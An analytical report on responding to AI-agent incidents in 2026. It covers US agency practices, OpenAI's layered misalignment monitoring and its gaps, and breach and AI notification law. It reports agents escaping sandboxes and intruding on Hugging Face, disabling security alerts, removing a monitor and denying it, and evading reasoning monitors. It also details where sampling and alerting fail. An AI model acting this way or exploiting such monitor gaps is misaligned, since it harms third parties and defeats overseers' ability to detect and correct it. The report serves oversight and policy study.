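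Before restarting, operators should rebuild from versions they have verified, check that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also record who accepted the remaining risk. For incidents in training, the agencies add a condition they call "training-safe recovery", under which the recovery should neither reinforce the conduct nor make later misconduct harder to detect. If a developer simply trains a model on the episodes that its monitor flagged, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour.

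### Whom the agencies want operators to tell

Under practice 8, operators should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only to reach the final target. This would have covered Modal's customer, whose sandbox the agents used as a base, and the people whose Hugging Face tokens the agents used in May. Operators can easily forget these intermediate victims because the investigation centres on the final target.

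Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. A transcript would have saved Hugging Face much of the work of reconstructing commands from fragments. The freight company could answer its main questions within minutes by reading the relevant page of the transcript.

The practice has two weak points. National Law Review's summary gives no deadline for the notice, so an operator could take four weeks and still claim to have followed the practice. The summary also refers to compromised or exploited systems, which is narrower than the definition of a control incident. An agent that sends false information through a public form has had an unauthorised interaction with an outsider, but it has hardly compromised the website. The practice might therefore not require notice to the Philadelphia police, unless an operator reads "exploited" broadly.

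Under Practice 9, operators should first meet their legal obligations, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The agencies then invite them to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. If several developers report near-misses, the government might notice a pattern that no single company can see. But a company has little to gain from reporting a near-miss that nobody else knows about, so companies will probably report few of them.

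The practices don't cover legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. National Law Review suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This is ordinary advice for a company facing lawsuits, but it can conflict with practice 8, because the timeline an affected party needs may be the document the lawyers most want to keep private. An operator can reduce the conflict by preparing a plain factual record for the affected party, separate from any legal analysis.

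The same paper predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If this happens, an operator that ignores the practices may have to justify that choice in court.

### What is missing for the organisations entered

The strongest public criticism of the practices concerns their audience. The co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga writes in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that his own tally is above 80. About half reached an outside party. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but none of the organisations he lists was doing either when it was hit. He also objects that the layers to monitor omit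 identity, meaning accounts and access tokens.

Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has a commercial interest in companies monitoring more of their own systems. The agencies state that the practices are primarily for organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and may also apply to those who deploy such agents, so they could also answer that they never set out to write for victims. CISA singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Within that scope, the practices help victims through notices, shared transcripts and a channel for reporting an agent's actions to its operator.

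This only partly answers the complaint about the audience. A hospital or shipping firm that receives a notice still has no federal guide to what it should ask for, which logs to save or how to check that the operator has told it everything. Such a guide could be short, and the agencies already have most of the material in practices 5 and 8.

The criticism about identity is stronger than the agencies' scope suggests, because an operator knows which credentials it issued to its own agents. A check in the harness for any other credentials would have raised an alarm in the freight case, and probably in several of the real ones. The agencies do ask operators to restrict agents' access and revoke credentials that an agent has obtained, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to a separate report by NIST and CISA on protecting identity tokens.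 Naming identity as a fifth layer would still be an easy improvement.

Participants in NIST's May workshop had asked for much the same. According to ExecutiveGov, they wanted stronger governance of the service accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. They also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services, so responders may have to withdraw its permissions instead.

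### NIST's planned revisions

NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises that workshop, sets out the agency's next steps. The most important is to update Special Publication 800-61, its core guidance on responding to incidents, with advice on autonomous agents, models, training data and the AI supply chain. Of the two parts under consideration, NIST has not yet committed to the one on misuse and malfunction, which would matter more to most of the affected parties in 2026.

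*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that the current version of the guidance is for every organisation's incident responders, not only AI developers. An update could therefore reach organisations that the October practices leave out, such as hospitals and shipping firms. It may be slow to arrive, since 13 years passed between the second revision in 2012 and the third in 2025.

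NIST also plans to examine how logging should change, which could lead to updates or additions to Special Publication 800-92, its guidance on managing logs. According to MeriTalk, the likely subjects are events in a model's life cycle, operating data, the origin of data and models, and forensic evidence. Separate work could establish common concepts for tracing what an AI system did. The most useful addition for an affected party would be a standard field for the credential an agent used and where it came from. Neither OpenTelemetry nor the IETF draft provides such a field.

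To inform this work, NIST intends to set up a community of interest on incident management, with workshops and practice exercises. It will also convene Task Group 8, a group of organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, to discuss monitoring and containment. Members of the group had already commented on the October practices. If the community of interest includes organisations whose systems agents have entered, such as Hugging Face, NIST will hear from people who have had to reconstruct what an agent did in their own systems.

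## Faster monitoring inside the laboratories, August to December 2026

No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning when they entered Hugging Face's servers in July, and OpenAI spent the following months working to fix this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed both blocking safeguards, which review actions before execution, and monitoring, which in OpenAI's usage mostly reviews them afterwards. Auto-review, a check in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, is a blocking safeguard. The main example of monitoring is the staged system that OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described on 29 October.

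### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review examines a proposed action before Codex carries it out, much as Anthropic's auto mode does for Claude Code. The models in the July evaluations ran without it, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI tested auto-review on trajectories from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls this finding preliminary but is more confident in the report's heading above it, which states that production guardrails "would have detected" the incident as unsafe.

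The test used recordings, and a recorded agent can't react to a refusal. Real agents often try something else. Suppose auto-review stops 90% of dangerous actions and an agent tries ten variations, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the software ends the session after three refusals, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%. Hundreds of agents that share a message board are harder to stop, because one agent's success may be enough for all of them.

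A refusal is therefore useful evidence as well as an obstacle. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, argues that an alarm should have gone off in the Medicare case when the agent was refused and tried another route.

The delay from each check limits how much an operator can review before execution. If a check takes five seconds and an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, checking every call would add almost three hours of waiting each day. A review after execution can take ten minutes without slowing the agent.

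OpenAI runs its training monitors separately from the training process. When a monitor flags an attempt, OpenAI neither changes the reward nor removes the attempt from training. It takes this approach because a model that earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct, an effect OpenAI had observed in earlier research.

Under this policy, an agent that cheated successfully still gets its reward, so training may reinforce the cheating unless staff fix the task or the scoring. Under the US agencies' October practices, recovery should neither reinforce misconduct nor make it harder to detect. OpenAI's policy clearly helps with detection but may reinforce the misconduct.

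By December, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company was also tracking how often monitors raised flags as training progressed, and considering this when deciding whether to continue or change a run. If staff favour runs with fewer flags, they may unintentionally favour models that hide misconduct better. But this creates much less pressure to hide misconduct than penalising flags in the reward would, because staff make only a few such decisions while training adjusts the model constantly.

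### From a light screen to a page

The staged system uses little computing power at first and more at each later stage. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical example in which the consultancy in the freight case runs the same system.

| Stage | What it examines | The freight company's price list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | The probes may or may not react to the login |
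| Layer 1: model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | The reviewer sees a login with a password from a public page |
| Layer 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history | The investigator finds the instruction to use only public sources |
| Layer 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network and system records | The records confirm a connection to the freight company and a 2 MB download |
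| Staff | The case as a whole | Someone decides whether to stop the agent |

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as it runs and estimates whether they match a pattern such as deception. OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible, which causes many false alarms. It is still studying whether they detect previously unseen kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next stage.

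Other companies' work supports using probes as a first screen. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to earn its reward, and probes that can detect it in real time. Goodfire has an interest in this result because it sells tools for interpreting models. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), probes use orders of magnitude less compute than classifiers built on language models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use them as a first stage. However, those systems screen for people misusing a model, not for misconduct by an agent itself.

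OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and training runs for its most advanced models straight to the model reviewer, bypassing the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. The reviewer checks this traffic each time an agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work into a summary. A turn can last for hours, so OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

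The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads further back, checks what the evaluation was for and reconstructs the sequence of events. The investigating agent can also run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. For sensitive workloads, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs and other system records before anyone gets an alert. This improves on the March monitor, which worked from the conversation alone.

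OpenAI uses two kinds of investigating agent. Security investigators look for cases that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape or unauthorised access. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. A case like the German wiki, where agents did a lot of damage without breaking into anything, could reach only the alignment investigators. OpenAI might then treat it as research again, while others repaired the damage.

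Top-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But OpenAI has too many false alarms to page staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. An alert at 6 pm on a Friday might therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday. All three security alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion came at a weekend and concerned an evaluation. If "frontier training" does not include evaluations like that one, similar alerts might also wait until Monday.

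OpenAI was still working on the automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. This would help at weekends, but only for workloads where OpenAI could accept an occasional needless pause.

### What a 5% sample can find

The random sample is there to catch what the probes miss. If the system selects each unflagged item independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it reviews at least one of n items is

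1 − 0.95^n

If each item independently has a 5% chance of being selected for review, the chance that at least one is selected is about 51% for 14 items and about 90% for 45. On average, the first item selected is the twentieth. Repeated misconduct is therefore likely to reach the reviewer eventually, but a single login to a stranger's server has only a 5% chance of doing so.

The calculation doesn't apply to frontier training or internal Codex traffic, since these skip the probes. The result also depends on what counts as an item. If the system selects whole trajectories, 14 suspicious steps in one trajectory count as a single item, and their chance of review is 5%, not 51%. If the steps belong to two trajectories, the chance is just under 10%. The published descriptions refer only to 5% of traffic or activity, so an outsider can't tell which figure is right.

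Reviewing an item isn't the same as recognising the problem. Suppose the reviewer misses half of the bad items it reads. If the misses are random, a second or third bad item gives it another chance. But if it simply doesn't recognise half of the kinds of misconduct, more examples of those kinds won't help. The table shows how much this matters:

| Bad items the probes missed | At least one reviewed | At least one caught, random misses | At least one caught, if half of all kinds go unrecognised |
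| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 14 | 51% | 30% | 26% |
| 45 | 90% | 68% | 45% |
| 90 | 99% | 90% | 49% |

The last column can never exceed 50%, however large the sample. It is probably the more realistic of the two, because monitors have systematic weaknesses. Arora expects them to miss slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, agents that edit their own logs, and permitted tools used for the wrong purpose. A reviewer that reads one agent's recent conversation could easily miss such coordination every time.

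An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 that METR examined. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not, apparently because plausible explanations made the actions look acceptable. This is only one incident, and in July the reasoning of OpenAI's agents was so frank that it would have helped a monitor. Reviewing actions both with and without the reasoning would be a sensible precaution, though it would roughly double the cost of that stage.

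Newer models may make the problem worse. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says responders could have interrupted the activity "well before our models were able to access external services".

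The dates in the technical report make that last claim doubtful. Hugging Face's data was first exposed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have arrived at 22:38 on 9 July, about 14 hours after agents began running code in the Modal customer's sandbox. The alert would have come before the agents began only if it preceded the exposure by more than 44 hours, which is a possible but unlikely reading of "more than 30".

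The starting point is also unclear. Agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI presumably dates the first escape to 9 July, when agents broke out of the sandbox itself. An alert on 9 July would still have been very valuable to Hugging Face, but less valuable to Modal's customer, whose system the agents used as a stepping stone.

The replay is weak evidence about the next incident because OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the July case and then tested them on that case. The company ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The replay also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June.

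A better test would freeze the monitors on a set date and then count how many of the incidents discovered later the monitors had flagged when they happened. The September incident, in which the monitors flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, comes closer to this test because it was real and unrehearsed. OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. Even if the incident had been a random trial, one success in one attempt would be consistent with any true detection rate above 5%, at 95% confidence. But it wasn't random, because an escape that every monitor missed would not be on the list.

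OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it has published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often even its best monitor fails. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on Terra and Luna, two other models from the same family. Part of that advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

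### Keeping monitors outside the agent's control

In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during two coding tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Monitors therefore need protection that an agent cannot change.

An agent's credentials should not let it change the monitor's code, settings, alert rules or logs. Any change to these should need approval from a person who knows that it affects monitoring. As with audit logs, an alarm should sound if a monitor stops reporting or the number of reviews suddenly drops. These controls are harder to maintain at an AI developer than at most companies, because monitors are software and agents now write much of the developer's software.

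The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring as it operated up to 21 July, but have not verified the fixes. One fix was still under way at the end of October, and METR corrected an earlier notice that all of them were complete.

The same review found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In March, OpenAI had said its monitoring covered over 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The two figures concern different months and may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is a good reason to treat a developer's own coverage figure as provisional until someone has tested it.

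### Coverage, delay and cost at other developers

OpenAI has published the most detail about its current system, so a comparison partly measures openness. The figures also come from different dates.

| Developer | Coverage | Timing | Published outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Every training run, evaluation and tool environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra; all internal Codex traffic | After execution; top alerts typically within 15 minutes | METR and Redwood Research, on the version up to 21 July |
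| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most high-risk internal use; some traffic through a 0.2% sample | After execution; human review days later | METR, in March and October |
| Google DeepMind, June 2026 | About a million coding tasks through a prototype | After execution; live for the agent Gemini Spark | None that Diario TI could find |

At Anthropic's sampling rate of 0.2%, 14 items would have less than a 3% chance of at least one review, compared with 51% at OpenAI's rate. It would take about 1,150 items to reach a 90% chance. According to Diario TI, the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations were in traffic that the company sampled at this rate, so it is unsurprising that nobody noticed them until Anthropic reviewed its old runs.

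Anthropic's figures come from its August risk report, which used data up to 15 July. The company has since extended its monitoring and removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Removing access protects outsiders better than a faster alert does, provided the evaluations really are disconnected.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to strong safeguards. They pointed to areas of reduced coverage and to slow human review. Their review was fairly light. They worked only from the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. Their conclusion will also not hold for long, because the models' abilities keep growing.

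Google DeepMind proposes to judge monitoring by coverage, ability to detect and response time. These are the right measures, and figures for all three would make developers much easier to compare. A vice-president told Fortune that part of the plan was already in production, but the company has not said which part. Diario TI's comparison does not include Meta, which had given METR non-public information about its monitoring early in the year.

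This monitoring mainly covers agents inside the laboratories. OpenAI also runs a version of its system on customers' tool use with models that pass its critical threshold for cybersecurity. That version can pause a conversation and automatically alert business customers, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers only part of the traffic from outside developers, and may have less context for customers who have been promised zero data retention. If the consultancy in the freight case used such a model, any alert would go only to the consultancy. The freight company would depend on the consultancy to read the alert and pass on the news.

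The developers' published accounts give little basis for comparing costs, but a rough calculation shows why OpenAI begins with probes. Suppose a developer has a million trajectories a day, a model review costs 30 cents and a probe costs a thousandth of that. Reviewing everything with a model would cost $300,000 a day. If the probes flag 2% and the system samples 5% of the rest, the model reviews 69,000 trajectories:

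20,000 flagged + 49,000 sampled = 69,000

69,000 × $0.30 + 1,000,000 × $0.0003 = $21,000 a day

With these invented prices, the probes cut the bill by 93%. Most of the remaining cost is for the random sample, so a developer under pressure to save money will be tempted to shrink it, even though it is the only part that can show what the probes miss.

Searching old records in a hurry is expensive too. OpenAI's search through its past data for further intrusions reportedly cost more than $500,000 a day in the autumn. METR's smaller review of the July incident also strained the available capacity. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the reviewers had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. Faster monitoring would give investigators a much shorter list of runs to start from, and affected parties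 could hear about the obvious cases while their own logs still exist. Investigators would still want to search old records whenever they learned of a new kind of misconduct.

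## What the law requires and whom it protects, at the end of 2026

Faster monitoring helps the freight company only if the operator passes on what it learns. At the end of 2026, no statute requires this in most cases. Data-breach laws mostly bind whoever holds the data, and the new AI laws require reports to public authorities. Contracts and negligence law require the operator to tell the company in only some of the cases that statutes leave out.

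The table lists the main instruments in order of effective date. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | Who must hear | Deadline | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US state breach laws (here California's) | The business that owns or licenses the data | Someone unauthorised acquires certain unencrypted personal data | The people concerned; also the Attorney General above 500 Californians | 30 days for the people concerned | 2003; 30-day limit since 1 January 2026 |
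| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | The agency or business that holds the data | A breach likely to cause someone serious harm | The Information Commissioner and the people at risk | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | 22 February 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data controller | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | 25 May 2018 |
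| GDPR, Article 34 | The data controller | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The people concerned | Without undue delay | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm | August 2025 |
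| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
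| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | A serious incident | The market surveillance authority | 15 days at most | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

None of these instruments requires an operator to tell a stranger that its agent has entered the stranger's system.

### Breach laws and the holder of the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The freight company is the controller for its records about its drivers. Its 72 hours to report a breach begin when it becomes aware of the breach, so they may never begin if only the intruder knows. The company can supply the information in stages, and it must document even the breaches it doesn't have to report.

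Breach laws sometimes require one company to tell another. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data for a controller must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. California requires a business that maintains data it does not own to tell the owner about a breach immediately. These rules would require the freight company's hosting provider to tell the freight company what it knew. They don't apply to the consultancy, which had no legitimate reason to handle the freight company's data.

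All 50 US states have a breach law, but their lists of protected data differ. California's list includes a name with a driver's licence number but not a name with a work email address. Australia's scheme depends on whether individuals are likely to be harmed. It probably required no notice from anyone about the Medicare portal, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal information.

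### European rules on logs and serious incidents

The EU AI Act has the clearest rule on keeping logs. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both their providers and the organisations that deploy them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

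The duty to report serious incidents also applies only to high-risk systems, so it is presumably delayed too. Providers will have at most 15 days to report, 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. But an agent that compares freight prices or writes code is not usually high-risk, so even in 2028 the consultancy might have no duty under the Act to keep the log that the freight company needs.

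Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones must track, document and report serious incidents, and the EU's code of practice adds deadlines for reporting. The code is voluntary, but its signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web notes that OpenAI signed the whole code and that the deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident.

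The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI might argue that the rules did not cover the research model behind most of the intrusion, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That argument would not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Any report would go to the authorities, not the public, so an affected party could not use it to find out what had happened.

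The flooding of the German wiki is harder to classify because, as The Next Web points out, it was neither clearly a cybersecurity breach nor clearly serious harm. The European rules therefore have much the same gap that OpenAI described in its own.

### What counts in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

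- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

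The Hugging Face intrusion probably did not qualify. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the item on deception could apply. The agents falsified some tool calls, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not its monitors, and that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased.

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October are a closer match, although they harmed no outsider. Under these laws, an agent lying to its developer about a monitor is closer to a reportable incident than an agent quietly copying files from a hospital. The Vanguard USA reports that in one case, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor from a user's code and denied it when the user asked. In the other, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to message the team on Slack.

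The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also criticises the high threshold for harm and says it is unclear what the companies' reports will lead to. California exempts the reports from public records requests. The state may pass them to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) warns that these copies may have trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, with the first report due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

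California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and reach $1 million per violation.

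Parts of SB 53 could still help an affected party. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, and members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to the state. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk the same penalty. If OpenAI wrote Kwon's promise of immediate notice into its framework, the Attorney General could arguably enforce it. The framework currently mentions only outreach that staff consider advisable.

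New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which Pozza and colleagues see as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

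The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider further reporting and publication rules, including rules on information after an incident and on "sharing plans and protocols". The office could perhaps use this power to require notices to affected parties. It will also collect three named contacts from every large developer, but only to answer questions from government, and its public list will omit their names. Giving affected organisations access to a monitored contact would be an easy improvement.

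Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and cover the safety framework and related publications. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor might check a developer's procedure for handling incidents without checking whether the developer had reported every incident.

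These laws contain few rules about logs. California requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, and the Illinois text requires them to keep the full audit report for five years after the model's last deployment. Neither period applies to records of an agent's tool calls.

### The freight case with personal data

Suppose the file on the freight company's server also contained the names and driving licence numbers of 400 self-employed drivers. As before, the agent copies the file on 14 September, the consultancy notices on 21 September, and its message reaches the freight company on 8 October. The table assumes that both companies and all the drivers are in the same place.

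| Place | Who must tell whom about the drivers' data | If the file contains only prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | The freight company tells the authority by 11 October and, if the risk is high, the drivers without undue delay | Nobody |
| California | The freight company tells the drivers by 7 November; 400 is too few for a report to the Attorney General | Nobody |
| Australia | The freight company finishes assessing the breach by 7 November and, if serious harm is likely, tells the Commissioner and the drivers as soon as practicable | Nobody |

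In all three places, the duties fall on the company whose systems the agent entered. The consultancy has no duties towards the freight company under these breach laws, and if it stays silent, neither the freight company nor the drivers may ever find out. The 24 days before the message arrives don't count against the freight company, but someone could misuse the drivers' data during that time.

An early message might also reduce what the freight company has to do. In Australia, it need not notify anyone if it acts before serious harm occurs and its action makes such harm unlikely. If the consultancy can show that it has locked and deleted the only copy, the freight company may be able to rely on this exception.

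In the EU, the consultancy arguably becomes a controller too, because it decides what to do with its own copy of the drivers' data. The GDPR normally gives a controller that did not get data from the people concerned up to a month to tell them that it has the data and where it came from. The consultancy would therefore have to tell the drivers by 14 October, unless an exception applied. The freight company might then learn of the intrusion from its drivers. If an agent posted the file on another website, the consultancy could also have to report a breach of its own.

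### The same login without personal data

Now suppose the file contains only prices and the password belonged to a shared account with nobody's name on it. The breach laws no longer apply, even though the agent did the same thing. The freight company does not have to notify anyone, and the consultancy still has no duty to notify the freight company.

The AI laws don't require anyone to report the copying. The consultancy uses a model but did not train one, so it is not a frontier developer. The company that trained the model would have nothing to report either, because copying a price list is far from a critical safety incident. No report would be required even if OpenAI had been running the agent itself.

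The price list may still be a trade secret. Both US and EU law can make it unlawful to use a secret obtained through unauthorised access, at least once the user knows or should know how it was obtained. From 21 September, the consultancy would take a considerable legal risk by leaving the figures in its report. It could remove them without telling the freight company anything.

### Contract, negligence and computer-misuse law

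A contract can create the duty that these statutes lack. For example, a company that buys an AI service can require its vendor to report any unauthorised action within 48 hours. National Law Review advises companies to review the clauses on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity in their contracts with model developers. A badly written confidentiality clause could stop a vendor from telling a stranger what a customer's agent had done. But no contract protects a stranger such as the freight company.

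Negligence law is more promising but less certain. The American Law Institute's Restatement of torts, an influential summary of US case law, describes a duty of care for someone whose earlier conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm. If an agent had disabled a hospital's alarms, the agent's operator would almost certainly have to warn the hospital. The case for a duty is weaker when the only loss is financial, as with a price list, because US courts often reject negligence claims for such losses. A court might use the agencies' October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, but only after finding that the operator owed a duty.

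Computer-misuse law prohibits the entry but does not generally require anyone to own up to it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue if its losses reach $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating counts. At $120 an hour, 50 hours of an engineer's time would be enough:

50 × $120 = $6,000

Intent is the harder problem, because the Act covers intentional access and it is unsettled whether a company intends what its agent does against instructions. An operator that knows what its agent is doing and lets it continue would find it much harder to argue that the access was unintentional.

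An operator with no duty to send a notice could still commit a crime by deleting logs or misleading investigators. In 2022 a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and hiding a felony, after he had covered up a data breach.

Cybersecurity laws follow the same pattern as breach laws. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to report it within 72 hours. Where appropriate, they must also tell the customers of the affected service. The directive may cover a large AI or cloud company's own services, but the company would not normally have to report an incident that disrupts only a stranger's server.

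### Official responses to the incidents

In early August, the attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve all potentially relevant records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that the demand covered notes the agent had left for itself about escaping its controls.

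Destroying evidence after receiving such a letter would be very risky, even though the letter is not a court order. In practice, the demand is stricter for OpenAI than any retention rule in the AI laws, because it has no expiry date. It applies only to OpenAI, so it doesn't protect the logs of other affected services.

The letter alleged possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general had little choice but to rely on these laws, because none of their 15 states has a comprehensive frontier AI law. California has one but was not among the 15, though its attorney general is reportedly investigating the intrusion, according to The Next Web. Alabama, one of the 15, has also issued a subpoena.

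A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Separately, 42 states issued a subpoena in June concerning advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and other business practices (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

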